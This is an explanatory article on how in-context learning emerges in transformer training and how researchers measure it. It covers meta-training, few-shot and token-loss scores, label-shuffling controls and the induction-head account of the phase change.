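# How In-Context Learning Emerges During Training, and How to Measure It

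## What in-context learning is and how a network is trained to do it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. A large language model given the text "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" will usually continue with "dog". Garg, Tsipras and colleagues use this example in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) to raise a question that researchers have debated ever since, which is whether the model learned something from those two word pairs or only used them to identify a skill it already had.

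Networks acquire the ability to learn in context during training, sometimes quite suddenly. The arguments about why this happens are easier to follow if you know what training changes and what goes on inside the network.

### Training and the parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes from those tokens; GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. For text, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 and a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69.

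Each training step runs the model on a batch of sequences, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the average loss, and slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many times. To find out when an ability emerged, researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and test each one.

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Most work on their inner mechanisms uses the description of the design in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then adds to these vectors, and a last step converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions,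 and a multi-layer perceptron, a small conventional network that works on each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vectors rather than replacing them, so later layers can build on what earlier layers added.

The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search request and the keys like the labels on a row of drawers, with the values as the contents. To update token *i*, the head

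- multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of each token up to that point, which gives one matching score per token;
- converts the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1;
- adds up the values in those proportions, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the vector of token *i*.

If a token puts weight 0.9 on one earlier token and 0.1 on another, it receives 0.9 times the first token's value plus 0.1 times the second's. The weights Aᵢⱼ make up the head's attention pattern and are recomputed for every input, unlike the network's trained weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine which tokens a head draws on, while separate matrices determine what information it moves from them. An attention pattern alone therefore doesn't show what information moved.

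### Meta-training

The most direct way to get in-context learning is to train for it. Meta-training means training one network on sequences from many tasks, where each sequence holds examples of a single task and then a query, here meaning a new input that the network has to answer. Garg and colleagues use about the plainest version there is. Their tasks are linear functions of 20 inputs, and their procedure runs as follows:

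1. Draw a task, which means drawing 20 random coefficients *w*.
2. Draw random inputs x₁, x₂, … and compute the answer y = w·x for each.
3. Feed the network the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … and have it predict every *y* from what came before it.
4. Average the squared errors over all these predictions and update the weights to reduce them.
5. Start again with a new task.

Each *y* in the sequence serves as the answer to a query, so one sequence trains the network to predict from no examples, from one, from two, and so on. Because *w* is redrawn for every sequence, no fixed set of coefficients is right for more than one. Storing an answer in the weights therefore helps the network very little, and it can lower its loss only by inferring *w* from the pairs in the sequence. An outer loop slowly changes the weights across sequences, while an inner loop runs within each sequence, in the network's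 activations, and leaves the weights unchanged.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, count the inner loop as learning if its predictions improve as the number of examples grows. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, also meets this criterion, and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) accordingly treats it as an in-context learner. A meta-trained network differs in that the outer loop found its fitting procedure, rather than a person writing it.

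Testing follows the same procedure without step 4, so the weights stay fixed. The experimenter draws tasks that were not used in training and records the error after each number of examples. Garg and colleagues did this with a transformer of 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. The tasks were linear functions with 20 unknown coefficients, which 20 examples are enough to determine exactly. On a scale where always answering zero scores about 1, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Even the best match among the 32 million coefficient vectors used in training would have left an error of around 0.2, so the network could not have been looking up a similar training task, at least for linear functions.

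### Three answers to one query

Quite different procedures can produce good predictions, and a smaller example shows how they differ. Suppose each task is y = wx with a single number *w*, and training contained only w = −4, w = 1 and w = 2. The context shows the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the query is 4. These pairs come from the task w = 3, which the network was not trained on.

A network that ignores the examples can use only what it learned in training, so its best guess is the average task, w = −1/3, which gives a prediction of about −1.3.

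A network that identifies a stored task checks its three candidates against the examples. The candidate w = 2 misses the two answers by 1 and 2, for a total squared error of 5. The totals for w = 1 and w = −4 are 20 and 245. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact form of this strategy for data with random noise in the answers. The strategy weights each stored task by exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error and σ² is the variance of the noise, and takes the weighted average. With σ² = 0.25, the value in the paper's main experiments, w = 2 gets practically all the weight, and the network predicts 8.

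A network that learns the new task ignores the stored list and fits *w* to the examples. It finds w = 3 and predicts 12. If it allows for noise, as ridge regression does, it computes w = Σxy/(Σx² + σ²) = 15/5.25, or about 2.86, and predicts 11.4. With only two examples, the noise term σ² is large enough relative to Σx² to pull the estimate slightly below 3.

This comparison only works if the query comes from an unseen task. If the context had shown (1, 2) and (2, 4), identifying and learning would both have led to 8, up to the same small correction for noise, so we could not have told them apart. Identification is the best possible strategy on the three training tasks, so a network that learns afresh does slightly worse on the tasks it was trained for. Raventós and colleagues nevertheless find that networks learn afresh once the number of training tasks passes a threshold.

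The standard terms don't fit these cases perfectly. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, without using the examples in the input. The network that answers −1.3 does this, and does it badly because the number 4 doesn't indicate which task to perform. In other settings, in-weights learning works very well. Kirsch and colleagues build each task by scrambling images of handwritten digits in a different way. A single scrambled image can be enough to determine the right label, and a network that sees no examples can fit many such tasks. Task identification falls in between, because the network uses the context to choose among tasks stored in its weights. It counts as in-context learning, since the examples improve the prediction, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) rightly warn in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in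 Transformers* that the two kinds of learning often do not separate cleanly.

### From recurrent networks to GPT-3

Meta-training is older than the transformer. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory forward. At each step, their network received the current input and the correct answer to the previous one, but not the current answer, which it could have copied. They trained it on 128 quadratic functions of two variables, with 1,000 examples of each. The resulting network of 5,373 weights could approximate a new quadratic function after about 35 examples. They also tried different recurrent networks on an easier set of Boolean functions, and only the long short-term memory design (LSTM), which is built to hold information over many steps, succeeded.

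Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained a network on images instead of functions. The network saw handwritten characters from five classes and had to name the class of each, receiving the correct label one step later. The classes and their labels were shuffled for each episode, so the network could not store the pairings in its weights. On characters it had never seen in training, it was right 36.4% of the time at the first appearance of a class, 82.8% at the second and 98.1% at the tenth. Random guessing would give 20% at the first appearance. Santoro and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to elimination, since a character unlike any seen so far probably has a label that has not come up yet.

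In-context learning also appeared in GPT-3, which was not trained specifically for it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained the model to predict the next token of ordinary text, with no episodes and no reshuffled labels. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. Results like this made in-context learning famous, but this one is fairly weak evidence of learning, since the facts must have come from the weights. GPT-3 could also use an invented word correctly after one definition, which is harder to attribute to knowledge stored in the weights. Brown and colleagues described in-context learning as the inner loop of meta-learning and deliberately left open whether that loop learns new tasks or recognises old ones.

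In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suggest that training on plain text can produce in-context learning because the text already resembles meta-training data to some degree. A rare name may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur ten times in one, so the surrounding text is a better guide to it than anything in the weights. If they are right, small meta-trained networks are a reasonable stand-in for large language models, and most controlled experiments on emergence assume this in some form.

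### Two meanings of the term

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two things, and some of their disagreements come from this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes both. The first is few-shot learning, which is what we have discussed so far. The prompt contains worked examples of a task, and researchers measure the model's accuracy on a query. The second is the fall in loss over the course of a text. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context, and the size of the drop shows how much the model uses context in general.

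Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning as a fall in loss at later tokens, which they measure by comparing the loss at an early and a late token (the token-loss difference). This lets them avoid choosing particular tasks, but they concede that it also fails to isolate any particular behaviour. For example, if a novel introduces its heroine in chapter one, her name is easier to predict in chapter two, which lowers the loss even though there is no task to learn.

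The term still has no settled meaning. Garg and colleagues use the few-shot meaning. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for the wide one. They argue that training on sequences will produce some form of in-context learning whenever earlier observations allow better predictions than the current observation and its position alone. On this view, few-shot learning is a narrow part of a spectrum that also includes following instructions and working out what a pronoun refers to. *Nested Learning* (2025) also adopts the most general definition, which applies to any architecture and training objective.

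The wide definition is a reasonable way to organise the subject, but it doesn't make few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference interchangeable. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different attention heads in 12 language models and found that the heads that mattered most for few-shot accuracy were mostly not the ones that mattered for the token-loss difference. So two papers that use different measures can report that in-context learning emerges at different points in training, and both can be correct.

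### Three views of where it comes from

Olsson and colleagues trace in-context learning to an attention circuit built around induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Kirsch and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues focus on the training data instead. They argue that a network moves from storing tasks to learning new ones once it has been trained on enough different tasks. Singh and colleagues describe in-context learning as a strategy that competes with in-weights learning and can emerge, lose out and disappear while the training loss is still falling.

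## Tests of whether a model uses the examples in its context

The three views make different claims about when in-context learning appears, so testing them requires a way to detect it at any checkpoint. A falling training loss doesn't show that a model is learning in context, because a network can also lower its loss by storing answers in its weights. Researchers therefore compare a model's performance with more and less context, or with correct and corrupted examples. These comparisons are simple to compute, but their results are easy to misread because a model can do better with examples in its prompt without learning which answer goes with which input.

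### Three scores and their weaknesses

For a meta-trained network, one score is the accuracy on the last query of a sequence minus the accuracy on the first. If A(k) is the share of test sequences in which the network answers the k-th query correctly, after seeing k − 1 examples, the score for a sequence with N queries is

A(N) − A(1).

Kirsch and colleagues use this measure on their scrambled-image tasks, which have ten classes with randomly reassigned labels. On an unseen task the first answer is a guess, so A(1) is about 10%. A transformer they trained on scrambled digits reached 73.7% after 99 examples of a new digit task, a gain of about 64 points. On photographs of house numbers it reached 14.6%, a gain of less than 5 points.

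A network that has memorised its training tasks scores zero on them because it already gets the first query right. A network that never gets anything right also scores zero, so A(1) and A(N), the accuracies on the first and last queries, are worth reporting separately. The score can also be high even if the network ignores the inputs. Suppose nine in ten items in each sequence have the same label, and that label varies from sequence to sequence. A network that always repeats the most common label so far will go from 50% accuracy on the first query to about 90% on the last.

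The usual test for language models is the difference between few-shot and zero-shot accuracy on the same questions, A(with k examples) − A(with none). But adding examples changes several things at once, because they show the model the permitted answers, the layout and the kind of text to expect, as well as how inputs pair with answers.

The layout alone can matter a great deal. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) had four language models judge whether a series of moves joined two segments of a path through a maze. Without instructions, the models averaged 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. Guessing would have given about 50%, since the test sets contained equal numbers of each answer. De Wynter counted replies in the wrong format as errors and attributes low scores such as the 9% partly to them. So a good part of the 68-point rise probably came from learning to answer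 yes or no in the right format.

A small few-shot gain can mislead too, because the zero-shot prompt may already describe the task. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures a description's value as the number of examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. In the paper's regression tasks with five unknown coefficients, a reliable description that gives each coefficient to within about 0.1 is worth about 106 examples to an ideal predictor. A model that made full use of such a description would have almost nothing left to learn from a handful of examples, so its few-shot gain would be close to zero even if it could learn well from examples.

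For running text, the token-loss difference is

L(50) − L(500),

where L(k) is the average loss at the k-th token of a text. The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. A fall of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token rises by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5.

This score is a difference between two losses, so it doesn't measure how good the predictions are overall. Suppose model A has a loss of 3.2 nats at token 50 and 2.8 at token 500, while model B has 2.8 and 2.4. Both score 0.4, although model B predicts as well at token 50 as model A does at token 500. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 4.1% and 6.1% for model A, and 6.1% and 9.1% for model B.

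Olsson and colleagues found much the same thing in real models. The difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 in a short window and then stayed there, in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion weights. A one-layer model never reached 0.4. The scores still varied little between models when Olsson and colleagues compared token 8,192, the last in the context, with various earlier tokens, so the choice of tokens doesn't explain the similarity. But the larger models predicted better at every position, and they gained most of their lead in the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts at token 50. So the near-constant score seems to hold for the later part of a text, but it doesn't show that small and large models are equally good at in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a further 0.4 nats may be harder to gain from a lower starting loss.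 The evidence for the larger models is also fairly coarse, with one training run per model and 14 or 15 checkpoints in each.

The score can go up when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that, in small models without multi-layer perceptrons, switching off most of the attention heads other than induction heads increased the score. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or the context, so damaging the general knowledge leaves more errors for the context to correct. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations also suggest that the score mostly measures copying.

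### Controls for the look-alikes

Testing a network on tasks absent from its training rules out plain memorisation. If accuracy rises within a sequence only on training tasks, the network is identifying stored tasks. If accuracy also rises on unseen tasks, the network can do more than identify stored ones, but how much more depends on how different the new tasks are. A network may treat a new task as a similar one it learned in training. Garg and colleagues ruled this out for linear functions. Kirsch and colleagues also changed the images, training a network on digits and testing it on pictures of clothes.

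Researchers also corrupt the labels in the context as a control. They do this in three ways, each of which leaves different information in the prompt. A prompt might contain four film reviews labelled positive, positive, positive and negative.

- Shuffling puts the same four labels in a new order, so the model can still see that most of them are positive.
- Random labels come from a coin toss for each review. This also destroys the proportions, though on average half of the labels will be right by luck.
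- Flipping replaces every label with its opposite. The examples still follow a consistent rule, but it is the reverse of the usual one.

If a model learns from the input-label pairs in its context, it should do worse when the labels are shuffled or random, and it should reverse its answers when they are flipped. Its answers will stay the same throughout if it ignores the labels.

If a network has learned fixed labels during training, researchers can test whether it uses its context by replacing them with new ones. In their 2023 work on transience, Singh and colleagues always gave each handwritten character the same label in training, so the network could answer either from the context or from its weights. For the test, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the two characters in each sequence. Only these two answers count, so chance is 50%, and a network can beat it only by using the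 character-label pairs in the context. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may be unable to use the pairs, or it may perform poorly when 0 and 1 replace the labels it learned.

To test for in-weights learning, Singh and colleagues left the query's character out of the context, so the label had to come from the weights. Chance accuracy is then 1 in 1,600 or 1 in 12,800, depending on the number of characters in training. This test can underestimate what a network has stored. In their main set-up, accuracy on training sequences was 100% while accuracy on the test was still rising very slowly. They attributed this to a difference between the test and training sequences, since the context in training always contained a match for the query.

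### Four test sets for one network

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) extends these controls to four test sets. The model is a two-layer transformer without multi-layer perceptrons, trained on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contains two characters with their labels, then a query character from the same class as one of the two. Each class keeps the same label throughout training. Suppose character X has the label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 31. A training sequence might be X 24, Y 25, X, with 24 as the right answer.

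| Test set | Sample sequence | Answer scored as correct | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL (in-context learning) | X 0, Y 1, X | 0 | 50% |
| IWL (in-weights learning) | Y 25, Z 31, X | 24 | about 1 in 12,800 |
| CIWL (context-constrained in-weights learning) | Y 24, Z 31, X | 24 | 50% |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24, X | 25 | 50% |

Chance accuracy is 50% on the ICL, CIWL and Flip sets because the scoring considers only the two labels in the context. The IWL set can't be scored this way because the right label isn't in the context, so the network has to find it among all 12,800 labels.

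Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) is a mixed strategy. The network has stored the link between character X and label 24, but it uses the link only if 24 appears somewhere in the context, next to any character. A network with ordinary in-weights learning (IWL) would also pass the CIWL test, so the sign of the mixed strategy is a high score on the CIWL set and a near-chance score on the IWL set.

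Comparing accuracy with and without examples is not enough to rule out this strategy. Without the context, the network would lose the list of possible labels and its accuracy would fall. The few-shot gain would therefore suggest that it learned from the examples, even though it did not use the pairing of labels with characters.

The two strategies give different answers on the Flip set. A network that follows the pairs in the context answers 25 and scores 100%, while one that relies on the stored link answers 24 and scores 0%. In Singh and colleagues' runs, the networks come to rely less on the pairs and more on the stored link during training. A score of 50% could mean that the strategies are equally strong or that the network is guessing, and we need the ICL and CIWL scores to tell which.

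### Language models with the wrong labels

The best-known test of this kind on language models seemed to show that it hardly matters whether the labels are correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared correct labels, random labels and no examples, usually with 16 examples in the prompt when examples were given. It tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing correct labels with random ones generally lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, and for most models random labels were still clearly better than no examples. When the models predicted labels directly, scores were 5 to 16 points lower with random English words as labels than with random labels from the right set. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.

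MetaICL, the only one of the six models with meta-training, had the smallest drop with random labels, 0.1 to 0.9 points. This counts against the expectation that meta-training makes a model learn from input-label pairs. A likely reason for the small drop is that a model can recognise many natural-language tasks from the input text. If it can tell that the inputs are film reviews, the labels add little. A model can't identify the linear functions of Garg and colleagues this way, because the inputs contain no information about the coefficients.

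Min and colleagues concluded that models rely less on the pairing of inputs with labels than people had thought. This doesn't show that models can't learn from the pairing, because a model that can already recognize a positive review doesn't need it. Even in their data, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, used prompts whose labels meant nothing. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these for each prompt because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative". With random natural-language labels, a model can only identify the task, which they call task recognition. With arbitrary symbols, it has to work out from the example pairs what each symbol stands for, which they call task learning.

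Across 16 datasets, accuracy with random natural labels hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. With eight of these examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about ten points. Accuracy with arbitrary symbols improved with more examples in large models but hardly at all in small ones. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the symbols as with correct natural labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during pre-training. They found that the two compete, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

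Task learning in this sense is fairly modest, because the model may already have the concepts of a positive and a negative review and learn only that "@" stands for one of them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of task recognition.

Flipping the labels of the examples in a prompt makes them conflict with what the model already knows. Wei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows its examples scores low. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones; reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, which could mean that they guessed every time or that they followed the examples half the time.

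The flipped-label test measures whether a model follows its examples or its prior knowledge when they conflict, so a model can do badly on it and still be good at learning new labels. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the same models after further training on instructions. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy against the true labels fell as low as 31%, which means it often followed the flipped ones, while Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below chance. But with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter version.

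Later results strongly suggest that labels matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that when LLaMa and Falcon models did better than guessing with normal labels, they usually did significantly worse with flipped ones.

Most of these experiments use tasks that probably appeared in some form in the models' training data. De Wynter instead used nine tasks that rely on natural language as little as possible. One is to decide whether a string of binary digits contains an even number of zeros. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE all improved with more examples, and average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples. With that many examples, replacing sensible instructions with random words made little difference, which suggests that the models inferred the task from the examples.

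However, the models learned some tasks much better than others. In the best setting for each task, average accuracy was 94% for finding a pattern in a string but only 63% for checking a path through a maze, although a simple finite-state machine can do both. Accuracy also fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples, most of all when the prompt had the model write out its reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but is a weak form of it.

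The comparison with conventional methods in the same study is less convincing. A small perceptron scored 95% on the even-zeros task, while the language models' best average was 80%. De Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so 95% was the highest possible score. But the conventional methods were trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100. The four language models also date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter left out reasoning models despite expecting them to do better, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

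It is also unclear whether the differences between models disappear with enough examples, as de Wynter's averages suggest. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in-context learning of formal languages differs substantially between models and depends on which tokens make up the language.

Translation needs a different kind of test because there is no short list of possible answers. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, use measures of similarity instead, and compute three scores during fine-tuning:

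- The in-weights score is the average similarity between the model's output with randomly chosen examples and its output with none.
- For the in-context score, they add a paraphrase of the test sentence, with the correct translation, to a set of random examples. The score is Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)·sim(ŷ, yⱼ) / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ), where K is the similarity of the test sentence x to example sentence xⱼ, and sim is the similarity of the output ŷ to that example's translation yⱼ.
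- For the copying score, they mismatch all the sentences and translations in this context. A model that matches inputs will reproduce the wrong translation that now follows the paraphrase. The score is the output's highest similarity to any of the other translations.

The in-weights score is calculated without the correct translation, so a model that produced the same bad sentence with and without examples would get a perfect score. Malu and colleagues treat the copying score as a stress test because mismatched contexts don't occur in training or normal use. When they fine-tuned models with randomly chosen examples in every context, the in-context score fell steadily. Including examples in the training sequences was not enough to preserve the models' ability to use them, presumably because random examples rarely help with the sentence being translated.

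### When shuffling the labels changes nothing

Suppose a team meta-trains a transformer on 64 two-class tasks, with eight examples and a query in each sequence. After 5,000 steps of a single run, the loss has fallen from 0.69, the value for guessing between two labels, to 0.45. On 200 test queries from the training tasks, the transformer is right 79% of the time, and its accuracy is still 79% when the team shuffles the labels in the context.

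The network has clearly learned something, but there is no sign that it uses the pairs. If it did, shuffling the labels should have lowered its accuracy. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), shuffling lowered a small transformer's accuracy from 78.3% to 49.6%, which is chance. The lack of a drop here also counts against the network using the pairs to choose among 64 stored tasks, since shuffled labels would have disrupted that too. More likely, it has stored which inputs go with which labels, or it recognises the task from the inputs alone.

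The team can narrow this down by removing the examples. If accuracy stays at 79%, the network answers from its weights. If it falls, the context matters in some other way, perhaps by showing which labels are possible. They could also compare the network's answers with those of ideal memorising and generalising predictors, as in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They should also check how many individual answers changed after the shuffle, because accuracy stays the same if as many answers become wrong as become right.

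These results don't show that the architecture can't learn in context, because training on only 64 tasks may not have required it. Kirsch and colleagues needed at least 8,192 tasks before their transformers learned new ones. That exact number won't carry over from their scrambled images, but it shows that a null result at 64 tasks is little evidence of what would happen at 10,000.

The run may also have been too short. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on linear regression and found that it learned the best answer that ignores the context before it learned to use the examples. Each of their tasks has D coefficients, and the coefficients and inputs have mean zero and variance 1. Without the examples, the best prediction is always zero, with an expected squared error of D + σ², where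 σ² is the noise variance. A new network that makes arbitrary predictions can reduce its loss to this level just by learning to answer zero. A test at that stage would have found no in-context learning, even though the network was about to acquire it.

Testing only a late checkpoint can miss in-context learning that appeared earlier in training and then disappeared. Chan and colleagues stopped training in one set-up after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues, who ran most of their 2023 experiments for 50 million steps, saw it disappear in the same set-up. Detecting this requires testing checkpoints from the whole run.

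One seed (the random starting point of a training run) is also too few to rule out in-context learning. If in-context learning emerges in a share p of runs, the probability that it emerges in none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, that probability is 50% for one run and about 3% for five. If it fails to emerge in three out of three runs, p could still be as high as 0.63 at the usual 95% confidence level.

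The test also needs enough queries to detect a small difference. With 200 separate queries for each condition and accuracy near 79%, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points either way, which is too wide to detect an effect as small as the average 2.6 points that Min and colleagues measured on classification tasks. Using the same queries in both conditions and comparing the answers query by query would usually narrow the margin.

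Finally, the team should try the shuffle on a network that has to learn in context, such as one trained with new labels in every sequence. If shuffling doesn't hurt that network's performance either, the test probably has a mistake.

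## The view that an attention circuit brings in-context learning about

Behavioural tests can show that a model uses its context, but not which part of the network is responsible. Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads, which complete repeated patterns, may produce most in-context learning. Repeating a phrase word for word is only a small part of it, so the hypothesis requires that these heads also match tokens that are merely similar, much as a nearest-neighbour method predicts from the most similar past case.

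Several results support this view. In every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues examined, induction heads and in-context learning appeared in the same short stretch of training. A change to the architecture that lets induction heads form earlier also made in-context learning appear earlier. Switching the heads off in small models removed most of the in-context learning. In a model with 13 billion weights, some of the heads that copy random text also matched words across languages and recognised simple categories. Together, these results make it unlikely that induction heads and in-context learning are unrelated. However, Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for large models preliminary and indirect, and their main results concern how loss falls from earlier to later tokens in a text, not few-shot accuracy.

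### Two heads that complete a pattern

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then some other tokens, and then A again. The circuit predicts B in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at B attends to the token just before it and copies information about A into B's vector. That vector now records both that the token is B and that it follows an A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A forms a query from A. This query matches the key of any token that follows an A, so the head puts most of its weight on B.
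3. The head copies the identity of B into the vector at the second A, and the last step of the network turns this into a higher probability for B.

The circuit works for any A and B, including a name that never came up in training, because it doesn't store a table of pairs. It needs two layers because a key in the first layer contains nothing about the preceding token. According to work cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026), a single layer is enough only if the network becomes exponentially wider. The circuit may have more than one version. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head finds the previous A and passes on its position, and that the induction head then attends to the position after that A.

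Researchers can identify this circuit from the weights of a very small model, but not yet from those of a large one. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice in a row, where familiar word pairs don't help predict the next token. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy of the sequence and raise that token's probability.

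The prefix-matching score measures the attention part of this definition. For a random sequence of n tokens followed by its repeat, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, with i running from n + 1 to 2n,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. With n = 4, the input might be P Q R S P Q R S. The score averages the weights from the second P to the first Q, from the second Q to the first R, from the second R to the first S, and from the second S to the second P, which is the token that followed the first S. Weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 would give a score of 0.8. Aoyama and colleagues use n = 50, and a head that spread its attention evenly would then score about 0.014. In models with very short contexts, high scores can arise by chance. With a context of four tokens, they found that a head would need 0.72 to be clearly better than random.

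A high prefix-matching score doesn't show that a head copies anything. Some heads in Olsson and colleagues' larger models score high on it but lower the probability of the token they attend to, so they aren't induction heads.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues computed the prefix-matching scores and the token-loss difference at many points in training. Both jump in the same window, and more than 75% of the final token-loss difference forms there. They put the window at about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which is perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models, but they give 1 to 3 billion when describing the small models. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, so the change took up roughly a fifth of their run and is abrupt mainly compared with the flat stretches before and after it.

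The change also appears in the ordinary training loss, as a bump in the curve where the loss falls more steeply for a while and then levels off. Most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would hardly affect this loss because it averages over so many tokens. The loss curves of one-layer models have no such bump, and these models never form induction heads and gain little in-context learning.

The model's predictions also change as we would expect from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book before and after the phase change. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before. This new mistake is good evidence because a general improvement in the model's knowledge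 of English wouldn't explain it.

The timing could still have another explanation. The phase change may be when a network learns to make one layer build on the output of another, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible at once. Larger models have more heads and so more room for such circuits. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative. The training schedule is a less likely cause, but in the small models the learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the phase change.

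The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning is also safer for the phase change than for the end of training. The token-loss difference stays nearly constant after the phase change, but the mechanisms behind it could change.

### Which of the evidence is causal

To get beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

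k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. At s = 0, the B in "A B" simply has the key of A, so a single head can find it without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads are behind in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it and two-layer models should acquire it sooner. Both happened.

This result is less specific than it looks, because mixed keys help any computation that depends on the previous token. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain, which allows for other mechanisms in larger models.

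Ablation gives more direct evidence. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports the effects of switching off individual heads in small models. In models without multi-layer perceptrons, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In models with perceptrons, induction heads also contributed, but how much is harder to tell because heads and perceptrons interact. The paper reports no ablations for the full-scale models.

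The table shows how Olsson and colleagues rate each of their six lines of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. This is much harder to establish than the claim that they account for some of it.

| Line of evidence | Kind | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys shift both together | Interventional | Medium | Weak |
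| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Strong without perceptrons, medium with them | No data |
| Some induction heads match abstract patterns | Plausibility | Not used | Suggestive |
| The known mechanism should help with prediction | Mechanistic | Weak without perceptrons, no rating with them | No rating |
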